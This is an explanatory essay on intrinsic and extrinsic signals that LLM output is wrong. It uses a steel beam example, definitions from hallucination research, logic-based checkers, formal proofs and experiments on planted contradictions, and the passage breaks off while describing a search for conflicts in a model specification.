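# Intrinsic and extrinsic signals of unreliable LLM output, and how each is verified

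## Two kinds of sign that an answer is wrong

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text piece by piece, following patterns learned from a very large body of text. Its output usually reads well, but some of it is false, and the false parts are as fluent as the true ones. Researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations, a term borrowed from psychology that still has no single agreed meaning.

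In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give two contrasting examples. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a model current in early 2025, for lead author Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. They also asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials, and two other systems did about as badly, with answers as high as 7.

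The right answer is 1, and anyone can find it by counting, because the word is in the question. The birthday is harder to check because a date such as 3 July is well formed and nothing in the question rules it out. A reader who sees three different dates can conclude that at least two are wrong, but has to ask Kalai or find a record to learn that all three are.

The miscounted Ds are an intrinsic signal, which is a contradiction within an output, or between the output and the supplied material, that reasoning alone can expose. Supplied material means the prompt and any documents or data the user gave the model with it. The wrong birthday is an extrinsic signal, which is a conflict between an output and something outside both the output and the supplied material. This may be a plain fact or a domain constraint, meaning a condition that any acceptable answer in a field must meet, such as a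 physical law, a limit in a design code or a property of a material. A reader can look for intrinsic signals with a consistency check, which uses only the output and the supplied material. Extrinsic signals require an outside check, which involves consulting a reference, running a program or simulation, or measuring something.

"Intrinsic" and "extrinsic" describe the evidence of a mistake. The same mistake can leave either kind of evidence, depending on what information the reader has available.

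### One beam, four faults

Suppose an engineer asks an LLM to check a simply supported steel beam, meaning one that rests on a support at each end and is free to turn there. The beam has a span L of 6 m and carries a uniform load w of 10 kN/m, roughly a tonne per metre. The stiffness of the steel, E, is 200 GPa. The second moment of area, I, which measures how well the shape of the cross-section resists bending, is 3.0 × 10⁷ mm⁴.

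Two results matter. One is the bending moment, the internal turning effect that the load sets up in the beam, which is greatest at midspan and bears on whether the beam is strong enough. The other is the deflection, the amount by which the beam sags in the middle. The standard formulas give:

M = wL²/8 = 10 × 6² / 8 = 45 kN·m

δ = 5wL⁴/(384EI) = 5 × 10 × 6000⁴ / (384 × 200,000 × 3.0 × 10⁷) = 28.1 mm

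(The second line works in newtons and millimetres, and 10 kN/m is the same as 10 N/mm.)

Now suppose the model gives the moment as 54 kN·m. A reader can catch this error by recalculating, without a handbook. The total load is 60 kN, so each support pushes up with 30 kN. That force acts 3 m from midspan and contributes 90 kN·m. The 30 kN of load on the same half of the beam acts, on average, 1.5 m from midspan and subtracts 45 kN·m. That leaves 45 kN·m, so the figure of 54 contradicts the load and span in the request. The recalculation requires some statics, so "reasoning alone" has to include whatever a competent person can work out without looking anything up. The boundary is therefore a bit imprecise, because one engineer can derive a formula that another has to look up.

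A reader can catch a different error without calculating anything, because the request and the answer contain all the information needed. The request limits the beam's sag to 24 mm. The answer correctly gives a sag of 28.1 mm but then describes it as acceptable. A tired reader may still miss the error if the two numbers are several pages apart.

If the same request omits the deflection limit, the model has to supply one. Here it uses L/200, which is 30 mm, and passes the beam because the deflection is only 28.1 mm. Each step follows from the one before, but the code for this building sets the limit at L/250, which is 24 mm, so the beam fails. The answer contains no sign of the error because L/200 looks as ordinary as L/250, so the engineer has to check the code to find it.

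The beam, the sag and the true limit are the same as when the request stated the 24 mm. Only the supplied material has changed, and that changes the kind of signal. An engineer who pastes the relevant clause into the request can check the answer against that clause by reading the request, without looking anything up, provided the clause is the right one.

Finally, suppose the beam is somewhat stiffer or the rule is looser, and the answer gets everything right, including the limit, so the deflection passes comfortably at 10 kN/m. But the real load on site is 12 kN/m, which would raise the original beam's deflection to 33.8 mm, over both the 24 mm and 30 mm limits.

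For instance, if the rules do allow L/200, an answer that passes the beam at 28.1 mm follows the rules but is still wrong about the building. No code or textbook records what stands on this floor, so somebody has to survey the site, which usually costs far more than a lookup. Strictly speaking, the model has made no mistake, since the request gave it the wrong load, but an engineer who relies on the answer will still be misled. The answer would also pass any consistency check, so passing one does not confirm that an answer is right.

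Under the 12 kN/m load on site, the moment is 12 × 6² / 8 = 54 kN·m, the same figure that recalculation ruled out earlier. An answer of 54 is therefore correct for the actual beam, even though it contradicts the request, which gives a load of 10 kN/m. The contradiction shows the engineer that the request and the answer can't both be right, but not which number is wrong.

### Where the words come from

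The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" became established in research on automatic summarisation, where a model condenses one document into a sentence or two. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, asked trained annotators to mark up one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. They called a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresented what the article said, and extrinsic if it added something the article did not contain. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, with Labour's Sadiq Khan as the likely main rival. Describing Khan as a former mayor in a summary was an intrinsic hallucination, because it combined terms from the article wrongly. Dating the election to 2016 was an extrinsic hallucination, even though the year was correct, because the article never mentioned it.

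Two years later, *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defined the pair more sharply, and many later papers cite its definitions. Intrinsic output contradicts the source, while extrinsic output can be neither supported nor contradicted from the source. If an article says that the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary that gives the year as 2021 contains an intrinsic error. If a summary adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine and the article doesn't mention this, the addition is extrinsic. Ji and colleagues note that such additions are "not always erroneous". Changing the test from misrepresenting the source to contradicting it reclassifies some cases. The London article neither says nor denies that Khan was once mayor, so on a strict reading of the newer definition the claim becomes extrinsic.

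Other papers define the distinction differently. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) uses "extrinsic" only for output that a reader cannot verify from the source or from external knowledge bases.

 

By the 2023 survey's wording, the date of 2016 would not count as a hallucination, since any encyclopedia confirms it. Gumaan (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, defines both types in logical notation. Let I(x) be the set of facts that the input x asserts. An output is an intrinsic hallucination if it contains a proposition p that is incompatible with I(x), and an extrinsic one if it contains a proposition q that I(x) does not entail. Read literally, the second condition covers every case of the first, because a set of consistent facts never entails a statement that contradicts it. Gumaan's prose narrows the second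 condition by adding that no accessible source can verify q, which again excludes the correct date.

All these definitions assume a source document, but people mostly ask chatbots questions without providing one. Nearly everything the chatbot writes is then "not verifiable from the source". *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for hallucination, therefore defines extrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data, and intrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the input. Neither definition depends on whether the output is true, which can lead to strange results. For example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 might name the Tokyo Games as the latest Summer Olympics after the Paris Games have taken place. This answer is false, but it is not a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. If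 a user gives a model a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where the document says they took place, the answer "Paris" is an intrinsic hallucination, even though it is true.

This division makes sense for a developer who wants to know whether a model absorbed its training data. It is less useful to someone checking an answer, who usually cannot inspect that data. Even Bang and colleagues have to use a substitute, drawing questions from Wikipedia and assuming that most advanced models trained on it. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns that comparing scores across hallucination benchmarks partly means comparing definitions.

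Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, credit the newer, training-data definition of extrinsic hallucination to Ji and colleagues, but Ji and colleagues' survey defined it by the source content. Another survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), keeps the older definition.

*LLM Hallucination Detection and Interpretability*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, uses the two terms almost the other way round. It calls a hallucination extrinsic when the model fabricates or misreports something on the basis of external information it received, and intrinsic when the hallucination stems from a false internal representation or faulty reasoning. In the beam example, an answer that ignores the 24 mm limit in the request would be extrinsic, and one that produces L/200 from the model's own faulty store of rules would be intrinsic. Both labels are the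 reverse of the ones above, and only the arithmetic slip keeps its label. Fraunhofer IKS sorts errors by where they arise because better document retrieval fixes some and better reasoning fixes others. But a reader sees only the text of the answer, where two errors with different origins can look identical.

Other work looks for contradictions within the model's own output, without comparing it to a source document. *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2023) studies pairs of sentences that one model generates about the same subject. If the two are logically inconsistent, at least one must be false, and a reader can tell this without looking anything up. In one example, ChatGPT describes the PlayStation 4 as the eighth generation of PlayStation consoles in one sentence and as the fourth in another. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language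 Models* (Cossio, 2025) extends "intrinsic" to cover such cases, for instance a summary that gives a person's birth year as 1980 and later as 1975. *HAD* (2025), a taxonomy built for training hallucination detectors, doesn't use the word but draws a similar boundary. It groups departures from the instructions, conflicts with the input and inconsistencies within the output, all of which can be judged without external facts.

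### The sense that applies from here on

The intrinsic signal, as the beam illustrates it, comes closest to Cossio's usage and to the grouping in *HAD*. It covers contradictions with the supplied material and contradictions within the output. A reader can also compare two answers to the same question by treating them as one longer output. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that puts a company's profit for the second quarter of 2024 at $3.7 billion and then, after a slight rewording of the question, at $4.1 billion. Neither figure reveals an error on its own, but they cannot both be right if they refer to the same measure of profit.

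A contradiction between an answer and a supplied text doesn't establish which is true. Hajji and colleagues imagine a text that dates the founding of Google to 2001 and an answer that says 1998. The answer contradicts the text but is correct, much as 54 kN·m was correct for the real beam. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that such disputes come from unstated choices about which "reference world" an answer has to match and which source takes precedence when two conflict. In their example, a passage says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, but a model asked where he lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone working on summarisation may well call that reply a hallucination, while someone working on general question answering may not. Both can see that the reply conflicts with the passage, so the conflict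 can be recorded as a signal before anyone decides what to do about it.

The extrinsic signal differs more from the summarisation sense, in which a statement was extrinsic if the source did not support it. An extrinsic signal requires a conflict with a rule or fact, and an unsupported statement may not conflict with either because it may be true.

Maynez and colleagues had annotators mark up summaries by BBC journalists as well as by four systems. The annotators found extrinsic material in 73.1% of the journalists' summaries and in 63% to 72% of the systems'. Maynez and colleagues presumed the journalists' additions to be factual and did not check them, but over 90% of the systems' extrinsic hallucinations turned out to be wrong once annotators could consult Wikipedia and Google. The intrinsic count did separate the two groups, at 7.4% for the journalists and 17% to 20% for the systems. The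 systems were small by present standards, so their error rate is weak evidence about current ones. But people who know their subject still add things that are not in the source, and readers are often glad of it.

Liu and colleagues therefore judge each claim true, false or unknown, and count only false claims as hallucinations. In the beam example, if the answer also mentioned that the steel is grade S275, that claim would be unknown. The request gives only the stiffness, which is practically the same for all common structural steels, so the grade cannot be determined from it. The claim may well be right, but someone would have to check the drawings or the mill certificate to find out.

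## What logic can and cannot show about an answer

A claim such as the steel grade fits everything in the request and may still be false. A little notation helps to pin down how far reasoning can go with claims like this. Let T be the statements in the output, C the supplied material, K the domain rules that somebody has written down, and W the facts, whether or not anyone has recorded them. A set of statements is inconsistent if valid steps lead from it to a contradiction, meaning some statement together with its denial. Logicians write ⊢ ⊥ when such steps exist and ⊬ ⊥ when they don't. An answer can then go wrong in three ways:

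- Intrinsic signal: T, C ⊢ ⊥
- Rule conflict: T, C ⊬ ⊥, but T, C, K ⊢ ⊥
- Factual error: T, C, K ⊬ ⊥, but T is false in W

The beam example had all three kinds of problem: the sag exceeded the limit in the request, a limit was looser than the building code allows, and nobody had surveyed the load. Rule conflicts and factual errors both give extrinsic signals.

Adding premises can create a contradiction but never removes one, so a reader who has the rules can find every contradiction that a reader without them can find, and some more. The supplied material may itself be inconsistent, for instance if a request describes an employee as both full-time and part-time. Any answer checked against that material will appear contradictory, so a careful reader checks whether the material is consistent before attributing the contradiction to the answer.

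A product from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, applies this kind of logic to LLM answers. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the product turns a company's written policy into logical rules, and each question and answer into logical statements. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, then checks the statements against the rules. One sample rule makes full-time employees with more than 12 months' service eligible for parental leave. For a full-time employee with 18 months' service, the product marks the answer "you are eligible" as "valid" because it follows from the rule, and "you are not eligible" as "invalid" because it contradicts the rule.

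Now suppose the employee has only 6 months' service and the model still answers "you are eligible". The verdict is "satisfiable", meaning that the answer could be true or false, because the sample rule covers only employees with more than 12 months' service. Most people would expect "invalid", and the company may well intend that nobody below 12 months gets leave, but the solver can't use that until someone writes it down as a second rule.

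"Valid" is a stronger verdict than "consistent" because the claim has to follow from the rules and the premises, but it still depends on the premises. AWS gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim they can hand in homework late. If the rules don't cover whether a note is genuine, the claim may be judged valid.

### Checks that refute but do not confirm

Masood and Nofal (2026), in *Can You Check That?*, put the limits of such checks in a general form. They wanted to know which network-management jobs a company can give to a small language model on its own machines. Let P mean that an answer is correct, and let Q be some condition that anyone can test cheaply. Suppose that every correct answer meets the condition:

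P ⇒ Q

Q is a necessary condition for a correct answer, so an answer that fails it is certainly wrong. The check is one-sided, because a wrong answer may also pass. Masood and Nofal call this an "intrinsic check", a broader term than "consistency check" as used here, because it also covers running code against tests or looking up the state of the network. The same logic applies to those checks.

One of their tasks is to turn a line from a computer's log, such as a record of a failed login, into a template by replacing the variable parts (the user name, the address, the port number) with wildcards. It must be possible to recover the original line by filling in the wildcards, so a template that doesn't allow this is wrong. But a template with too many wildcards also passes this test, even a useless one that replaces the entire line with a single wildcard.

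Failing a check proves an answer wrong only if every correct answer would pass. To check translations of written requests into network settings, Masood and Nofal require the number of rules in the output to roughly match the number of clauses in the request. A correct answer that merges two clauses into one rule could fail this check, so designers also need to measure how often a check rejects correct answers. Some tasks have no usable check of this kind. In a multiple-choice test of telecommunications knowledge, every option is a well-formed answer, and nothing in the question rules out the wrong ones.

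How much to trust an output that passes a check depends on the check's false-accept rate, which is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Masood and Nofal measured rates from zero to 30%, depending on the task. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model produces 100 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, and 8 of the wrong ones contain a contradiction. A perfect consistency check rejects those 8 and accepts the other 92, of which 12 are wrong, so the false-accept rate is 12/92, or 13%. Suppose also that 7 of those 12 break a written rule and the other 5 are wrong only about the facts.

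| What the reader checks | Rejected | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | False-accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Contradictions | 8 | 92 | 12 | 13% |
| Contradictions and written rules | 15 | 85 | 5 | 6% |
| Contradictions, written rules and facts | 20 | 80 | 0 | 0% |

The consistency check raises the share of correct answers from 80% to 87%. Searching harder for contradictions can't bring the error rate below 13%, because the check in this example already finds them all.

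More generally, let e be the share of outputs that are wrong and d the share of wrong outputs that contain a contradiction. For a perfect consistency check:

false-accept rate = e(1 − d) / (1 − ed)

If 5 outputs in 100 are wrong and 2 of those contain a contradiction, 3 of the remaining 98 are wrong, or 3%. If 20 are wrong but only 2 contain a contradiction, 18 of the remaining 98 are wrong, or 18%, which is hardly better than the 20% without checking. So the check becomes less useful when a model becomes more consistent without becoming more accurate. The calculation assumes that every contradiction comes from a mistake in the output, but it may come from a mistake in the request.

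### Physical laws on paper

Some of the rules in K, such as those for units, signs and conservation laws, take almost no effort to apply. They are facts about the world that people learned by measurement, but a reader who accepts them can test an answer with pencil and paper.

Suppose someone drops an object from a height h of 20 m and asks a model how fast it lands. Gravity, g, is 9.8 m/s². The answer v = 2gh must be wrong because its units are m²/s², which aren't units of speed. The answer v = √(gh) has the right units and gives 14 m/s, but it violates conservation of energy. Each kilogram loses gh = 196 joules of potential energy in the fall, but at 14 m/s it has only v²/2 = 98 joules of kinetic energy. The correct formula is v = √(2gh), which gives 19.8 m/s. If downward is positive, an answer of −19.8 m/s is also wrong, because it would mean the object was rising.

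The answer of 19.8 m/s passes all of these checks, but it is far too fast if the object is a sheet of paper, because air resistance takes away most of the energy. The person who asked didn't say what they were dropping. To verify the answer, someone would have to find out what the object is and then either model the air resistance or time the fall.

By the definitions used here, conservation of energy belongs to K, so an answer that violates it gives an extrinsic signal unless the supplied material includes the law. In practice, an engineer already knows the law, and applying it takes no more effort than spotting a contradiction.

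*FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Hamdi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulation code written by LLMs, lists checks that engineers have developed from such principles. It covers the finite element method, which divides a structure into many small pieces and solves for how they move under load. For example, the forces at the supports have to balance the loads, and a symmetrical structure under a symmetrical load has to deform symmetrically. A reader can often check these from the printed results. Other checks require someone to run the program. In a patch test, a small group of pieces has to reproduce a simple, uniform deformation that engineers can work out exactly. In a mesh convergence study, engineers make the pieces progressively smaller to see whether the answer settles. These last two are outside checks by the definition here, even though nobody measures a real structure.

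### Right equations, right theorem

Engineers who run simulations distinguish verification, which checks whether they solved their equations correctly, from validation, which checks whether they solved the right equations. The answer of 19.8 m/s for the sheet of paper correctly solves an equation that ignores air resistance, so it would pass verification but fail validation.

Verification requires only T, C and K, plus perhaps some computer time. Validation requires W, usually from an experiment. Validation is also one-sided, because a simulation that matches one load test may still be wrong at a higher load or in the cold.

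Machine-checked proofs in mathematics have a similar weakness. People and AI systems write proofs in a language called Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement is a theorem, but it may not express the problem the mathematician had in mind.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with three Lean versions of the standard theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (A compact set is, roughly, one that is bounded and includes its edges.) One version is faithful. Another omits the requirement that the set contain at least one point, which makes it false, because a function on an empty set has no maximum. The third is trivially true and has nothing to do with the theorem. The false version is easier to catch, because it can't be proved and may well be disproved. The trivial version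 is worse, because the kernel will accept a proof of it. In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, 19% of the formal statements produced by an AI translator departed from the original in some way.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, calls such cases misformalizations, and its contributors have fixed 291 of them. Some are bad translations of a clear statement. In others, the original statement leaves out a condition that mathematicians take for granted, or is itself wrong. The formal version of problem 124 in an online list of problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős accidentally included an extra assumption. Partly by luck, an AI system called Aristotle proved the statement without using that assumption, so its proof also covers the intended version.

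Sometimes nobody knows which version of a problem was intended. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the problem's wording on the website was vague when an AI system first proved a version of it. It wasn't clear that Erdős had meant that version, and a further AI proof in January 2026 settled the matter. The kernel can't answer this sort of question because it checks a proof only against the formal statement.

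To reduce the risk, *Formal Conjectures* has experts review each statement and has AI provers try to prove or disprove the whole collection. Inspecting the results mostly turns up misformalizations, because when a hard problem falls too easily, the formal statement often describes a different problem. It also helps if the statement exists before the proof does. When OpenAI proved in 2026 that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, it didn't write the statement it had to prove. Its Lean proof used the one already in *Formal Conjectures*, with changes only to things like imports and notation.

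### Is the line arbitrary?

Arguably, hardly any contradiction in ordinary prose is purely logical. For example, "born in 1980" and "born in 1975" contradict each other only if we assume that people are born once. On this view, an intrinsic signal is just an extrinsic one that relies on knowledge everybody shares.

The objection is right about prose. Even the choice of logical vocabulary brings in assumptions, as *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) shows with the sentence "Every student passed some exam". One translation treats passing as a relation between a student and an exam:

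∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y)))

In one translation, for every student there is some exam that the student passed. In another, having passed an exam is a single property that every student has. If we add that Ana is a student and that there were no exams, the first translation gives a contradiction, but the second doesn't, because nothing in it connects the property to the existence of an exam.

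The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic is still useful, but it depends on which premises are stated. If they include "people are born once", the two birth years contradict each other and no one has to look anything up. Otherwise the reader has to supply that premise, which takes no effort in this case. Supplying a clause from a design code takes more work, and the distinction is meant to keep track of that work. A study that reports a percentage of "intrinsic errors" should therefore say which premises it allowed.

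The line also moves when people write rules down. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for doing this on a large scale. Much of what experts know never reaches a document, they say, because writing it down doesn't seem worth the effort. AI systems learn much of it anyway, both good habits and bad, and nobody can check the result against a source. They propose structured records, called Knowledge Objects, that would state a piece of expert reasoning, its evidence and the conditions under which it holds, so that people could inspect and approve it. They also point out that sampling a model several times and comparing the answers can't replace such a record, because a mistake the model learned consistently will appear in every sample.

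This proposal is untested, and it's unclear who would write all these records. Writing a rule down also shifts the work to whoever has to find the right clause or survey the floor before anyone else can paste the result into a request. If the written rule is wrong, readers will reject good answers because they contradict it.

### The cost of looking for contradictions

If a set of statements in full first-order logic (the kind with "every" and "some") contains a contradiction, a search through all possible proofs will eventually find it. But the search may take impractically long, and if there is no contradiction it may never end. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every such set, whether it is consistent. So a reader who has found no contradiction can't always tell whether to keep looking. For simpler statements joined only by "and", "or" and "not",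 some procedures always reach an answer, but none is known to be fast in every case.

Reading more carefully doesn't always reveal a contradiction, because claims can be consistent in every pair and still be inconsistent as a whole. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026) prove this in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*. For example, suppose Ann, Bob and Cy are each in one of two rooms. The claims are that Ann and Bob are in different rooms, that Bob and Cy are, and that Ann and Cy are. Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three can't.

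They also give a case in which every claim matters. In everyday terms, it is like a report on a row of lamps, each either on or off. The report has one claim for each neighbouring pair, either that the two lamps match or that they differ, and a final claim that the last lamp matches the first. It is consistent only if the number of "differ" claims is even. Changing any one of the claims about neighbouring pairs changes whether the report is consistent, so a reader who skips one cannot tell whether it is.

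Repairing an inconsistent set of claims is also hard. He and colleagues show that finding the fewest claims to delete is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in all cases. A report with 30 claims has 435 pairs but more than a billion subsets. In practice, most conflicts probably involve only a few claims, and repeatedly splitting the set can locate a small conflict in a manageable number of steps. That requires a reliable judge of whether each subset is consistent, and the LLM that He and colleagues use as the judge makes mistakes.

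Developers of working systems usually avoid the worst cases by restricting the language. AWS advises customers to keep exponents and irrational numbers out of their rules, which limits the product's use in engineering, where formulas often contain powers and square roots. The product returns "too complex" when the input exceeds what it can process.

### From prose to logic

Someone or something has to translate prose into formal logic before a solver can use it. Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, point out that handing the reasoning to a solver moves the errors to this earlier step. "Every student read a book," for example, may mean that each student read some book, or that they all read the same one. Clark and Katz cite audits in which up to 48% of the sentences had more than one legitimate reading.

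Clark and Katz's own system uses a hand-built grammar of English to work out the possible readings of a sentence, and a solver to test whether the LLM's translation is equivalent to any of them. It accepts the translation if it finds a match, rejects it only after searching all the readings without finding one, and otherwise abstains. When they used it to screen translations for reasoning problems, the answers it let through were all correct, but this result covers only the problems on which the system didn't abstain. Acceptance also shows only that the translation matches some permissible reading, which may not be the one the writer intended.

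In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) had an LLM translate 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine into logic, along with background constraints such as flow rates never being negative. To look for ambiguity, they translated each requirement several times and used a solver to compare the versions. For 12 of the 64, the versions disagreed. For example, translations of a permitted temperature range of 33 to 40°C differed over whether 33 and 40 themselves were allowed. After the LLM reworded the 12 requirements, the translations of each one agreed.

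Agreement between translations is also a one-sided test, because the same model may misread a sentence the same way every time. Hall and Eiers also had the LLM turn the logic back into English and then into logic again, and all 64 requirements came through unchanged. Clark and Katz warn that in this kind of round trip, a systematic error in the first translation can survive the translation back.

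A solver can help a great deal when the translation is good. Hall and Eiers asked an LLM 65 questions about what the machine must do in a given situation. Without feedback, 55.4% of its answers were correct, meaning that they followed from the formal requirements. This rose to 98.5% when they told the LLM which requirements an answer had broken and gave it a concrete situation in which the answer failed. If the formal requirements contain a mistake, the corrected answers will contain it too.

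One of their findings shows how K and W can differ. The solver marked as redundant a requirement about what happens when the pressure in the patient's venous line falls below its lower limit, because another requirement keeps that pressure at least 22.5 mmHg above the limit. The solver treats "must stay above" as "does stay above", but on a real machine a tube can come loose and the pressure can fall below the limit. An engineer who deleted the redundant requirement would be deleting the one meant for that case. Hall and Eiers sensibly treat such results as prompts for human review.

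### Many small checks on a limited budget

When a full check is too much for one person, a series of small ones may be enough. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when this is true. They start from interactive proofs in theoretical computer science, in which a weak verifier tests a powerful prover's claims by asking unpredictable questions. Their prover is an LLM, and their verifier is a person who gets tired and makes mistakes.

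Suppose a small check, done properly, passes a false claim with probability at most q, and the person does it properly with probability at least c. Then a false claim passes with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

If q̄ is the same for every check, the chance of a false claim passing n checks in a row is at most q̄ⁿ. The person rejects the claim at the first failure and accepts it once this bound is low enough. Zhang and colleagues prove that the bound holds however the LLM adapts its answers. But each extra check also makes it more likely that a true claim is rejected, because the LLM may give a poor reply or the person may make a mistake.

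Zhang and colleagues' best example is matrix multiplication. An LLM claims that Z is the product of X and Y, where all three are 20 × 20 tables of numbers. The verifier picks a random column t of zeros and ones, calculates X(Yt) and Zt, and compares the results. If Z is wrong, the results differ at least half the time, wherever the error is. The aim is to accept a false claim at most 5% of the time and reject a true one at most 10% of the time. With five such checks, the bounds are 3.3% and 8.9%, which meet both targets. Doing the full multiplication once would be conclusive if the verifier never made mistakes, but Zhang and colleagues assume that a person gets it right only 93.8% of the time. The bound on accepting a false claim is then 6.2%, which misses the target.

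The margin is narrow, since four checks are too few and six push the bound on rejecting true claims over 10%. The comparison also depends on assumed values for how demanding each task is. If the full multiplication is half as demanding as Zhang and colleagues suppose, its bound falls to 3.4% and it also meets both targets.

Small checks do much worse on a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as no speaker being in two places at once. If only one requirement fails, a random check has a 1 in 100 chance of testing it. If a person does each check properly 90% of the time, q̄ is 0.991, and it takes 332 passed checks to bring the chance of missing the failure below 5%. Going through the whole list once would take 100 checks and settle the question if nobody made a mistake.

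The two cases differ in how likely a single check is to expose an error. The random column mixes every entry of a row together, so one check is likely to expose even a single wrong entry. Most long documents are more like the schedule. If one figure in a 100-line calculation is wrong, spot checks will probably miss it, unless a total or balance at the end depends on every line.

Nobody has yet tested whether people are as reliable as the theorems require. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which a second LLM acted as verifier and challenged the first one's answers, but carried out none of the prescribed checks. On a set of graduate-level science questions, this worked fairly well for two of the three pairs of models. On a harder exam, one verifier accepted without revision 32% of the false answers and only 25% of the true ones.

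## Experiments that look only at the model's own answers

People increasingly use LLMs to search long documents for contradictions because the task is tedious. Researchers test this by planting a contradiction in a text and seeing whether a model reports it. They also ask a model the same question many times and compare the answers. Both checks use only the output and the supplied material, but researchers need to know the right answers to score the results.

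### Planted contradictions

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, gave ten models a description of a fictional map in which the distances and directions between places could not all be true. They asked each model for the direction from one place to another, and told it to reply "INCONSISTENT" if it found a contradiction. Across 380 samples, GPT-4o reported the contradiction 15% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 58% and o4-mini 99%.

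No single statement on such a map looks wrong. The map has as many relations as places, so some of the steps must form a loop, and a reader can find the contradiction only by adding up those steps and seeing that they don't lead back to the start. GPT-4o probably missed the contradictions because it couldn't add up the steps. When it worked out directions from a consistent chain, its error rate was above 70%, compared with about 3% or less for o4-mini. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, all did better than GPT-4o, but their results varied widely. o1-mini came close to o4-mini, at 91%, but DeepSeek-R1 missed more than 40% of the contradictions.

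The test has two weaknesses. Lin and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, and a model that called every map inconsistent would score 100%. The 380 samples may also all come from one map, since their fictional map has 20 places, which form exactly 380 ordered pairs.

They also looked for contradictions that models produce by themselves. For example, they asked a model who was born earlier for every pair in a set of 20 historical figures. If the model puts A before B, B before C and C before A, at least one answer is wrong. Even o4-mini's answers about older historical figures conflicted with the best overall ordering about 15% of the time. When the researchers trained a small model, Qwen2-7B, on the correct dates and locations, it became more accurate on single facts but less consistent in its comparisons on all five datasets.

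### Missing steps and wrong numbers

In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) gave four small open models worked solutions to school maths problems and asked whether the answer followed. The models accepted 78% to 99% of the solutions that lacked a required step. The largest model, with 26 billion parameters, accepted 95%.

These figures look worse than they are. Suppose a solution states that there are three boxes of four pens and then gives the price of 12 pens. A reader can fill in the multiplication and reasonably say that the answer follows. Madiraju likewise notes that a judge may be right to pass a solution if the missing step can be inferred. A missing step is also not an intrinsic signal as defined here, because leaving out a step doesn't contradict anything. The model with the 99% pass rate replied "VALID" to 148 of 150 items, so it was hardly judging them.

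The 26-billion-parameter model was better at spotting invented facts than missing steps. It rejected 29% of the solutions with an invented fact, 5% of those with a missing step and 2% of those left intact.

A wrong number in the middle of a calculation is a real contradiction, because a reader can check it against the problem. Madiraju tested this on the smallest of the four models by having it continue a calculation rather than judge one. The model flagged a corrupted number only 34% of the time. When the corruption came late in the calculation, it reached the right answer in 35% of cases, compared with 98% when Madiraju deleted the number instead, because the model then had to work the number out again rather than carry on with a wrong one.

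Invented premises had a similar effect. One problem gave no prices. When its question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio" and asked for the total in dollars, the model replied that the problem contained no financial information. When it began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model multiplied and answered 42. A usable premise made the four models 8 to 30 percentage points less likely to object than a useless one. Accepting the premise is often reasonable, since the person asking may stipulate a price, but it is riskier when the premise comes from a faulty search result or another program.

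Within each model family, the tendency was weaker in larger models but didn't disappear. Madiraju didn't test any of the leading models, so the percentages are weak evidence about them.

### Searching a rulebook for conflicts

A current model can find contradictions in a long text, but it needs a lot of help. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, searched for contradictions in OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. Their system, VeriSpec, uses Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026.

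VeriSpec counts 405 rules in the document, which makes 81,810 pairs. Most pairs are unrelated, and an exception elsewhere in the text often resolves an apparent conflict. VeriSpec therefore attaches the relevant examples and exceptions to each rule, and sorts the rules into 32 groups by topic and level of authority. The document already specifies which rule takes precedence when the levels differ. The LLM then examines each group five times. To report a conflict, it has to describe a specific situation in which both rules apply, argue that no response could satisfy both, and explain why the surrounding text doesn't resolve the conflict.

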